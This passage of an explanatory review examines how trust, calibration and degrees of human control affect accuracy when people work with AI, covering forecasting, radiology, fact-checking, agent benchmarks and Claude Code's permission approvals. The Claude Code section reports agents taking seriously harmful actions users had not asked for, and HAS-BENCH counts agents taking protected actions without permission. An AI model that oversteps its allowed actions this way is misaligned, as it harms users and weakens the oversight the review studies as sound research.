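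- Capability: how informative the AI's evidence is, which they compare with the person's.
- Overlap (λ): the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.
- Awareness (α): how much of the overlap the person allows for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).
- Trust (β): how much weight she gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount and 0.5 means half the weight.

The model expresses evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". If H is the person's log-odds, A is the AI's and β is the trust weight, someone who ignores the overlap in their evidence answers "yes" when H + βA is above zero. Someone fully aware of the overlap reduces the weights to allow for the shared part. With full awareness and a trust weight of 1, the pair is always at least as accurate as the better of the two alone, so any shortfall in the model must come from the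 person's behaviour.

For people who ignore the overlap completely, Kong and colleagues find three regions:

| Region | Most accurate option | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment | Person alone | Weak AI, high overlap |
| Complementarity | Person with AI | AI neither too weak nor too strong for the overlap |
| Automation | AI alone | Strong AI |

The boundaries depend on c, the AI's capability divided by the person's:

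- The pair beats the person alone when c > (β + 2λ - 2)/β.
- The pair beats the AI alone when c < [2β - 1 + √((2β - 1)² + 8βλ)]/(4βλ), for any overlap above zero.

Less trust can help near the lower boundary. When the overlap is 90%, an AI improves the accuracy of someone who gives its evidence full weight only if it has more than 80% of her capability. If she gives its evidence half weight, the threshold drops to 60%. For example, if a person is right 76.0% of the time alone and the AI is right 72.3% of the time, the AI has 70% of her capability. Her accuracy with the AI is then 75.8% at full weight and 76.1% at half weight. Trusting the AI less helps her because it limits the double-counting, although the benefit in this example is tiny.

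With a stronger AI, distrust has the opposite effect. When the person's evidence and the AI's overlap by 50%, the AI alone outperforms the pair once it is 1.62 times as capable as the person, provided she gives it full weight. If she gives it half weight, that threshold falls to 1.41 times. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI and on the evidence the two share, so a researcher cannot assign a fixed loss to low trust.

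Kong and colleagues also divide the person's total loss into two costs. Writing accuracy as Acc(α, β), they define:

- cost of ignoring overlap = Acc(1, 1) - Acc(α, 1)
- cost of undertrust = Acc(α, 1) - Acc(α, β)

As with reliance and discrimination loss, the costs are defined to add up to the total, but their causes interact. The cost of undertrust depends on how aware the person is of the overlap, and it can be negative when distrust protects her.

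### How much trust was worth in ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a study in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The experimenters randomly gave each worker either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. In the part of the study that Kong's team used, workers recorded an answer and their confidence, saw the AI's response and then answered again. The estimates come from 2,199 such pairs of answers by 315 workers and exclude cases in which the AI gave no definite recommendation.

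AI assistance raised the workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%, but they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight (β = 0.285, 95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). Workers with GPT-4o still followed it in about 70% of disagreements, because its evidence was often strong enough to change their minds despite the low weight they gave it.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
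| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Effect of a simulated rule for calibrated trust | +2.6 points | -1.4 points |

In Kong and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o did better alone than with a worker, which put it in the automation region. With Llama, the difference between the pair and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance. Riedl and Weidmann found that GPT-4o did better with a person than alone. Kong and colleagues left out the cases without a definite recommendation, which may have favoured the AI.

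To estimate the gain from better-calibrated trust, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled disagreements between the workers and the AI in the workers' place. The rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, it followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements and recovered 2.6 points. With Llama, it scored 1.4 points below the real workers. The workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, but the rule could not.

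The 2.6 points are only a rough estimate of the loss from misplaced trust. The AI's record on each question came from up to 50 separate attempts, which no worker saw, so part of the gain may come from extra information rather than better trust. Workers could also have gained more than 2.6 points, since always following GPT-4o would have gained them 3.3.

Trust and awareness were also hard to separate in the data. Two ways of estimating the trust weight gave similar results, 0.285 and 0.254. For awareness, the same methods gave 0.315, meaning workers mostly ignored the overlap, and 1, meaning they allowed for all of it. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimate of the overlap was small, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. For workers who ignored the overlap and had a trust weight of 0.285, the model predicts harm only when the overlap exceeds 86%, so low trust would have prevented little harm.

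### Radiologists who discounted a better AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger problem with shared evidence, from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of various conditions. The experimenters varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The AI was an image classifier from 2019.

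The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they did not ignore it. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what the same radiologist thought of the same patient with and without the AI. In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists read 60 patients' images four times each, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In another, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' images without the AI and then again with it. The researchers fitted this equation to the results:

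log-odds with the AI = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds without the AI

An ideal radiologist would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI added to her own reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. This b is close to the trust weight in ChatBench, but the two studies define their weights differently, so the match may be a coincidence.

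Discounting the AI could not by itself explain the harm. Someone who merely gives good evidence too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough, so she still does at least as well as she would without it. Since uncertain predictions made the radiologists perform worse, they must have made another mistake, and ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own fits the data.

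In an invented example, 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist estimates from her own reading that a patient has a 60% chance of having it, and the AI estimates 30%. Both have seen the same shadow, so the AI's lower figure may be a reason to lower her estimate. But if she treats the AI as independent, she will take its 30% as further evidence of illness, because it is well above the usual 10%. If she gave the AI's evidence full weight, she would raise her estimate from 60% to 85%. If she gave it a weight of 0.26 and her own evidence full weight, she would raise her estimate only to 68%. Discounting the AI limits the damage from double-counting here, as it does in Kong and colleagues' model.

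Giving the AI's evidence little weight doesn't necessarily reflect distrust. In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% of respondents thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. People can also discount an AI because they overrate themselves. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring said that overconfidence explained most of the problem in a separate experiment with fact-checkers, whereas the radiologists mainly underrated the AI. Training people to trust the AI more would be a poor remedy for overconfidence.

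Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, given how the radiologists behaved. The best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its predictions. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would have gone to a radiologist using the AI. The best control arrangement therefore depended on how people used the AI's advice.

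### What the calculations need

All these methods need ground truth or an accepted substitute, which many decisions lack. Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, and their conclusions held when they defined the correct answer in several other ways. Open-ended work is even harder to assess with these methods, and Moehring told Krass that generative AI has no natural benchmark for ideal use. Kong and colleagues could study GPT-4o because the workers were answering multiple-choice questions.

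The methods also need the person's own answer, and asking for it can change how she relies on the AI. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's from the start. The original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that answering first lowered the reliance loss and slightly raised the discrimination loss. A researcher who asks for a first answer to measure misplaced reliance may therefore reduce the loss she wants to measure. Repeated readings weeks apart avoid this problem but take a great deal of expert time.

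Researchers can say much less when people don't give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider people who see the AI's recommendation from the start and either accept or override it. Suppose the AI is right in 7 of 10 yes-or-no cases and a person accepts 7 of its recommendations. If she overrides the three wrong ones, she gets all 10 cases right, but if she overrides three correct ones, she gets only four right. A person who accepts 70% of the recommendations can therefore have an accuracy anywhere from 40% to 100%. Similarly, a person with a final accuracy of 70% could have accepted anywhere from 40% to all of the recommendations.

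The acceptance rate can still rule out complementarity. If the AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who overrides more than 20% of its recommendations will do worse than the AI alone.

Benchmarks based only on accuracy leave out the time and effort of checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person may rationally accept the AI's answer even when her own would more likely be right, because working it out isn't worth the effort. An accuracy benchmark would count this as over-reliance, although it could be the more efficient choice. Agarwal and colleagues included radiologists' time, at $10 per reading, when they calculated who should read each X-ray. At that price, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed finding cost less than $100.

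Finally, the losses describe choices within one control arrangement. Guo and colleagues assume that the person picks one of two answers, which doesn't fit a radiologist who rewrites half of a draft report. Even where the assumption holds, a change in control can leave both losses unchanged. Suppose that in the 1,000-case example the AI decides a random half of the cases by itself, including 125 of the disagreements. The person decides the other 125 disagreements and still follows the AI in a random 40% of them. The AI is right in 75 of the 125 disagreements it decides, and she is right in 60 of hers, so the total score rises from 820 to 835. The best possible score falls from 950 to 900, because she can no longer correct 50 of the AI's mistakes. The reliance loss is still 0.5 and the discrimination loss still 0.8, because the possible gain and the number of correct answers she loses have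 both halved.

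## How does the degree of human control change speed and accuracy?

Giving people more control over an AI can raise or lower accuracy, depending largely on when they can step in and what they can change. Researchers have tested this by varying the control people had in forecasting, fact-checking and work with AI agents. Most of them measured accuracy more carefully than time, so the evidence on speed is weaker.

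### Small adjustments to a better forecaster

Control can improve accuracy by making people willing to use the AI. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a mathematics test. Participants could use forecasts from a statistical model, which they knew missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and they made smaller errors as a result.

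The size of the permitted adjustment had little effect on how many people chose the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose it when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively. Participants did not use all the freedom they had, and those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by an average of 1.33.

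The adjustments themselves did little for accuracy. In a third experiment, people who had to use the model unchanged for ten forecasts made significantly smaller errors than people who could adjust it freely. Everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts:

| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
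| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

People picked their own method, so the differences between rows may partly reflect skill. But participants whom the experimenters offered limited adjustments also did better overall than those offered free adjustments.

A rough calculation suggests that control improved accuracy mainly by getting more people to use the model. If 32% of people use the unchanged model and the rest rely on themselves, these error figures give an average error of about 22.5 percentiles. If 76% use the model with limited adjustments, the average falls to about 19.5. Of that 3-point improvement, 2.8 points come from more people using the model. The calculation is only illustrative because it combines results from two experiments.

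Control also changed trust. For the second ten forecasts, 30% of the people who could adjust the model in the first round chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who could not. Part of that difference may instead be because the people who could not adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not seen how large their own errors were. After the second round, the people who had been able to adjust the model in the first also reported more confidence in it relative to their confidence in themselves.

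These results depend on the model forecasting better than people and having all the relevant information. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may help when people have information the model lacks. A teacher who knew that a student had been ill on the day of the test would have good reason to move the forecast by more than 2 percentiles.

### Routine work and breakdowns

The forecasting model made errors but never stopped working. In research on industrial and aviation systems, experimenters often make the automation fail partway through. In the thirty-person simulation, for example, people who had not been doing the task themselves recovered worse. Researchers who pooled 18 such experiments in 2014 found the same trade-off more widely. Within each experiment, they ranked the set-ups from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that order matched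 the order of performance. Tau runs from -1 (exactly opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

| Performance | All experiments | Experiments where the automation went from analysing to choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| While the automation works | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| After it breaks down | -0.34 | -0.90 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine work but worse recovery from breakdowns. The trade-off was sharpest when the automation recommended or chose actions rather than only analysing information. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of what the system is doing, which prepares them to take over. However, the right-hand column covers only six experiments, and even fewer tested a breakdown.

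The correlations show the direction of the two effects but not their size, so they aren't enough to determine how much control people should keep. That decision also depends on how often the automation fails. If more automation improves routine performance by G and worsens performance during a failure by L, it improves average performance as long as failures occur in less than G/(G + L) of cases. For example, with invented values of 4 points for G and 40 for L, the break-even failure rate is 4/44, or about 9%.

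Researchers dispute whether such results carry over to real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, discuss the same 18 experiments and doubt that data of this kind can predict performance in complex systems, which they consider essentially unpredictable.

### Who decides which cases a person handles

Two arrangements can give a person the same amount of work but produce very different results. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues studied classification tasks in which either partner could hand cases to the other. The AI was more accurate than the people. Together, people and the AI outperformed the AI alone when the AI passed cases to people, but not when people passed cases to the AI.

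For example, suppose an AI is right on 95% of 60 easy cases and 55% of 40 hard ones, so it gets 79 of the 100 right. A person is right 70% of the time on both kinds.

| Who assigns the cases | Cases the person decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the AI decides everything | 0 | 79 |
| The AI passes on the cases it finds hard | 40 | 85 |
| The person keeps 40 cases at random | 40 | 75.4 |

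The person decides 40 cases in both shared arrangements, but she gets the ones where she is the better judge only when the AI selects them.

Fügener and colleagues attribute people's poor delegation to a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people did not know which cases they themselves were likely to get right. Reluctance to use the AI does not explain the poor delegation. According to *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, the working-paper version of the study, participants tried hard to follow a delegation strategy when they had one. People are unaware that they lack this metaknowledge, so persuading them to trust the AI more would not fix the problem.

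*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) works out which cases people should decide in a fact-checking task. Online participants classified statements as true or false, and the AI gave a probability x that each statement was true. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the AI's own answer is right with probability x or 1 - x, whichever is larger. The researchers measured V(x), the probability that a person who has seen x gives the right answer. The most accurate policy is to let the AI decide whenever its chance of being right is higher than V(x), and to leave the other cases to people.

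Suppose, with invented values of V(x), that people are right 88% of the time when the AI's confidence is 95%, and 72% of the time when it is 60%. The AI should then decide the statements with 95% confidence and leave those with 60% to people. The real participants were less accurate than the AI when it was confident, and Moehring told Krass that some overrode it even at 95%.

In the second round of the experiment in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) planned to have 2,000 participants judge eight statements under each of several arrangements, and eventually compared five. Accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases in which it was confident and people decided the rest with the AI's estimate in view. Hiding the estimate made no detectable difference. Agarwal and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion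 about radiologists, who rarely did best as AI-assisted readers. When people had to decide every statement, showing them the estimate clearly helped, and a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact probability.

This method comes close to studying control apart from trust. V(x) already contains the effects of people's trust, overconfidence and effort, so the researchers could predict each arrangement's accuracy without measuring them. The method works only if people respond to a given estimate in the same way under every arrangement. This assumption held well enough in the experiment, where all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results, but it may not hold over months of work in which people see only the cases the AI finds difficult.

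The best division of work also changes as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. The best division still left people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one, and it was negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all. They ran no new experiment, so they had to assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the older one's.

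### When the AI acts over many steps

Classifying a statement takes one decision. An AI agent may take dozens of actions, and a person can answer its questions, correct its drafts or approve what it does. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, compared levels of human involvement on 397 tasks, including customer service, coding and planning research. They ran three levels on the coding and research tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

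| Tasks | Agent alone | Equal partners | Human leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (30) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Coding (115) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |

The humans in these tests were simulated by GPT-4.1, which also played the agent and was the default judge of the results. The simulated humans never got tired or bored and had no other demands on their time. They often held information that the benchmark's designers had hidden from the agent, so involving them was likely to help somewhat. The figures therefore show how much useful, well-timed answers could help, but they don't measure what a busy person would contribute.

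The large gain on research tasks was also unusual. GPT-4.1-mini solved 6.7% of them without the simulated human and 40.0% with it. DeepSeek-V3 solved 20.0% either way, while Claude Sonnet 4 and a small Llama model solved none. Claude Sonnet 4 usually delivered a finished proposal but made little use of its partner. On airline bookings, GPT-4.1 itself did worse as an equal partner than alone, solving 3 of 31 tasks instead of 5. All of these models are well behind the best agents of late 2026, which might need less help or make better use of it.

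Human-led teams solved 27 research and coding tasks that equal partners had not, but failed 13 that equal partners had solved. On research tasks, 8 gains and 7 losses left a net gain of one, while the human's share of the steps rose from 7% to 14%. Wu and colleagues traced the losses to premature interventions and to redundant or distracting information. "Leading" meant that the simulated human volunteered prepared information at a fixed point, so the comparison reflects the timing of help more than who had authority.

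In another test, the researchers allowed the simulated human only one kind of involvement at a time. The first three rows below show the share of tasks solved among those the agent had failed alone. The last row shows the share of tasks in which the agent took no protected action without permission.

| What the task involved | Answering questions | Giving feedback | Approving or stopping actions | All three |
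|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| Checking work in stages | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| Goals that change midway | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |
| Actions that need permission | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |

Letting people approve or stop actions was essential for preventing unauthorised ones, but it was the least useful kind of involvement when the agent lacked information. Allowing all three kinds of involvement was best only when the goals changed midway. Some of the differences are small and some results come from few tasks, so the exact ranking matters less than the contrast between preventing unauthorised actions and supplying missing information.

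Real people also use the same controls in very different ways. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override at any time. Some rarely intervened, some stepped in briefly and handed control back, some alternated with the agent throughout, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. On a set of standard tasks, the average task lasted 117 seconds, of which people's own actions took up 24. An average for the whole group therefore combines people who nearly always left the agent alone with people who did much of the work.

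Well-timed requests for help may save some of that effort. The same researchers trained models to predict when a user would want to step in. Users rated agents with these models 36.8% more useful, but the ratings did not measure time saved or errors avoided.

### Feeling in control

Better controls can also change how people feel about an agent without changing what they achieve with it. In *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), 37 people supervised an agent that worked across several applications. Every participant tried both instructing the agent by chat and using a panel that listed what it should change, what it must leave alone and what the applications currently showed. In the panel, they could also edit the goals, save checkpoints and undo steps. The agent's actions came from the same recording in both arrangements.

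| Measure | Chat | Control panel |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 5.56 |
| Trust in the agent (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 5.54 |
| Successful interventions by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Median time to intervene | 65.7 seconds | 85.3 seconds |
| Confidence in answers about what had changed | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Sets of answers that were fully correct | 45.0% | 57.1% |
| Overconfidence gap | 25.8 points | 13.2 points |

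The overconfidence gap is confidence minus accuracy, so a smaller gap means people had a more realistic idea of how much they knew. The gap was about half as large with the panel as with chat, because participants were equally confident but more often right. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from 21 sets of answers with the panel and 20 with chat. Two fewer correct sets with the panel would have left a gap of 22.8 points. The time difference could also be due to chance.

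The rise in trust was clearer, and the controls alone caused it, since the agent behaved identically. Some extra trust may be reasonable when people can undo mistakes, and participants rolled back the agent's work 17 times with the panel and 4 times by chat. But with the panel, they felt more in control without being any better at correcting the agent. If people follow an agent more often after getting new controls, researchers cannot assume that the controls affected reliance directly, because trust may have changed too.

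Yang and colleagues also tested the system behind the panel without participants. The system included a separate check that the agent had changed only what it should. An agent using the system completed 21 of 36 tasks, while an agent that acted directly completed 18, but the full set took about 2.2 times as long with the system.

### Approving every command

Requiring an AI to get a person's approval before it acts seems to give that person firm control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains an unusually large test of how well such a rule works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent asks the developer for permission to run commands. In auto mode, an automated check lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones.

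Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures imply the following overlap:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
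|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the automated check, the testers would have stopped only six dangerous commands that the check missed, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Repetition made human review worse. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

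A detection rate this low makes human review inefficient as well as unsafe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes five seconds to read, a developer who detects 13.6% of dangerous commands would spend about ten hours reading requests for each one she stopped. At a detection rate of 5%, she would spend about 28 hours. The frequency and the time per request are invented, but whatever their values, the reading time per dangerous command stopped is inversely proportional to the detection rate.

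These results call for caution because Anthropic sells the product and published them to justify changing its default setting. The testers worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own code, so they had nothing of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. The company also does not report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in this test. A check can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands of every kind, and each false alarm wastes time.

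Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is less rigorous. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so differences between users or grading errors could explain some of the gap.

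The evidence on output is weaker still. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. These customers were not randomly assigned to auto mode, so the most active or skilled developers may have adopted it first, and they might have produced more anyway. The count also leaves out how many pull requests the team accepted and how long colleagues spent reviewing them. Auto mode plausibly increases output, because developers no longer have to stop and answer each permission request, but the 25% figure cannot show by how much.

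In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove they are careless, because if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The planted commands are stronger evidence, since most testers approved them when they should have refused. By Anthropic's count, 62% of developers had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A company's policy on human control may therefore differ from what its developers actually do.

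When Claude Code instead presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of plans. Part of the difference must come from what they are judging, since a developer can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, while most single commands are routine. But developers also see a plan before the work begins, when changing direction is easy, and they have opinions about what it proposes. Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans, so nobody knows whether people would catch more of them there. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still advises developers to review the agent's actions themselves.

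A developer who approves every command has more nominal control, because she can refuse any step, but her effective control depends on whether she notices the steps she should refuse. A researcher who measured control only by counting approvals would rate someone who approved a hundred requests without reading them above someone who read one plan closely and sent it back.

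## Does better-calibrated trust improve results?

Better-calibrated trust can improve results if it changes which of the AI's answers people follow, and if the person and the AI tend to be wrong in different cases. The possible gains are sometimes large, but the usual ways of improving calibration have had mixed success.

### From belief to result

Suppose a nurse and an AI disagree about whether a patient is in danger. Her beliefs about the AI influence whether she follows it, and the result depends on whether she or the AI is right. Lee and See noted that circumstances such as a lack of time can keep people from acting on such beliefs. Even when the nurse does act on hers, the result can be bad because the AI is unreliable for patients like this one.

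A better decision then has to lead to better care and a better outcome for the patient. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, describe this longer chain and examine the decision step in four medical studies with 330 clinicians. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied considerably between the studies, so high agreement is weak evidence of a benefit.

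### How closely reliance follows stated trust

People who say they trust an automated system more are only slightly more likely to use it. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) pooled studies that measured trust by questionnaire and recorded how often people used the automation or agreed with it. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from -0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) found that increasing the automation's reliability raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as their use of it.

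Many of these studies involved older automation. Recent experiments with AI advice found somewhat closer links between trust and following the advice. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between people's trust and how often they switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and following the AI's recommendation, which means trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in whether people followed it.

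Other influences help explain the gap. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence, so someone who trusts an AI but trusts herself more may rarely use it. Convenience matters too. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were sceptical of AI's competence but relied on it heavily, partly because social barriers discouraged them from asking human experts. The kind of trust may also matter. Of the kinds of trust studied in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people followed it.

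A weak correlation here shows that researchers can't replace recording what people do with a trust questionnaire. Calibration could still be useful, because it concerns how one person's trust varies between cases, while these correlations compare different people.

### Nurses with accurate and misleading predictions

An experiment with intensive-care cases shows how much can depend on following the AI at the right moments. The researchers published the study in npj Digital Medicine and describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten past cases and rate their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant rating emergencies high and other cases low. Participants worked without AI, with an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting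 relevant data, or with both.

Compared with working without AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% means that a participant no longer distinguishes emergencies from other patients, and a larger fall means that she worries more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

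An average would hide both effects. The table below combines the midpoints of the two ranges, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, in invented proportions. The last column assumes that participants recognise every misleading prediction and perform as well as they would without it.

| Share of cases with misleading predictions | Average change in performance | Average if participants ignored misleading predictions |
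|---|---|---|
| 10% | +43% | +54% |
| 36% | About 0 | +38% |
| 50% | -24% | +30% |

At 36%, a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the AI made no difference, although it strongly affected performance in both kinds of case. At 10%, the average looks good enough to justify using the AI, even though judgement is much worse for one patient in ten. Most real predictions fall between the two extremes, so the averages would be less dramatic.

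The gap between the last two columns is the value of perfectly calibrated trust, which grows as misleading predictions become more common. The participants lacked such trust. According to the researchers, participants could not reliably tell when predictions were right, and lack of effort did not seem to be the cause. Adding the highlighted notes made no significant difference.

### Quiz teams that outperformed the best AI answer

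People in another study were much better at telling good AI answers from bad ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On one type of question, a team of up to three people agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
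| Team's first answer, without AI | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI answers, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two AI answers, chosen after the fact | 77.6% |
| At least one right answer from the team or the AIs | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The 77.6% standard is demanding because it assumes that someone who already knows the right answer picks between the two AIs. Teams exceeded it because they sometimes knew an answer that both AIs got wrong. They also occasionally worked out a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first, which is how the final score could exceed 81.2%.

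Good switches far outnumbered bad ones. Teams kept 98.0% of their correct first answers, so abandoning correct answers lowered their overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. When their first answer was wrong and an AI offered the right one, they adopted it 94.4% of the time. Many of these choices were easy, however, because in about half of all cases the team had no answer or little confidence in the one it had, and it then nearly always took an AI's answer.

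Teams based many decisions on agreement between answers, which sometimes led them to the wrong one. If one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other gave the right answer, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. If both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

Teams also improved with experience. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament, while their error rate fell from 28% to 18%. The questions changed between rounds, so better-calibrated trust may not explain the whole improvement.

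On another type of question, an AI could answer without consulting its team, but the team could mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. But 73% of muting decisions came later than the ideal moment, often after the AI had already lost points. To control the AI well, teams therefore had to notice quickly when their trust was misplaced.

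These results probably overstate what most workplaces could achieve. The question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI had different strengths, and the players were experts who could discuss each answer. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Ways to improve calibration

Researchers have tried several ways to help people follow AI at the right moments. Few experiments measured accuracy, time and people's opinions together.

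| What people are asked to do or shown | Effect on accuracy | Time | Do people like it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the AI's answer | Mixed | 19% longer in one experiment | Slightly less in one experiment, especially people who enjoy hard thinking |
| Explanations | Can help when checking them is easier than doing the task | Extra reading, seldom measured | Trust rises slightly |
| The AI's confidence | Unreliable alone, better with an estimate of the person's own accuracy | Little reading, but estimating a person's accuracy takes preparation | Ratings mostly unchanged |
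| The AI's record by subject | Promising but untested in the quiz study | Unknown | Unknown |

An early test produced encouraging but limited results. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The researchers called these three designs "cognitive forcing" because they push people to think before accepting a suggestion.

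| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy, and people still did worse than the AI alone. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. Because this small loss applied to three times as many meals, it nearly cancelled the large gain on the meals where the AI was wrong.

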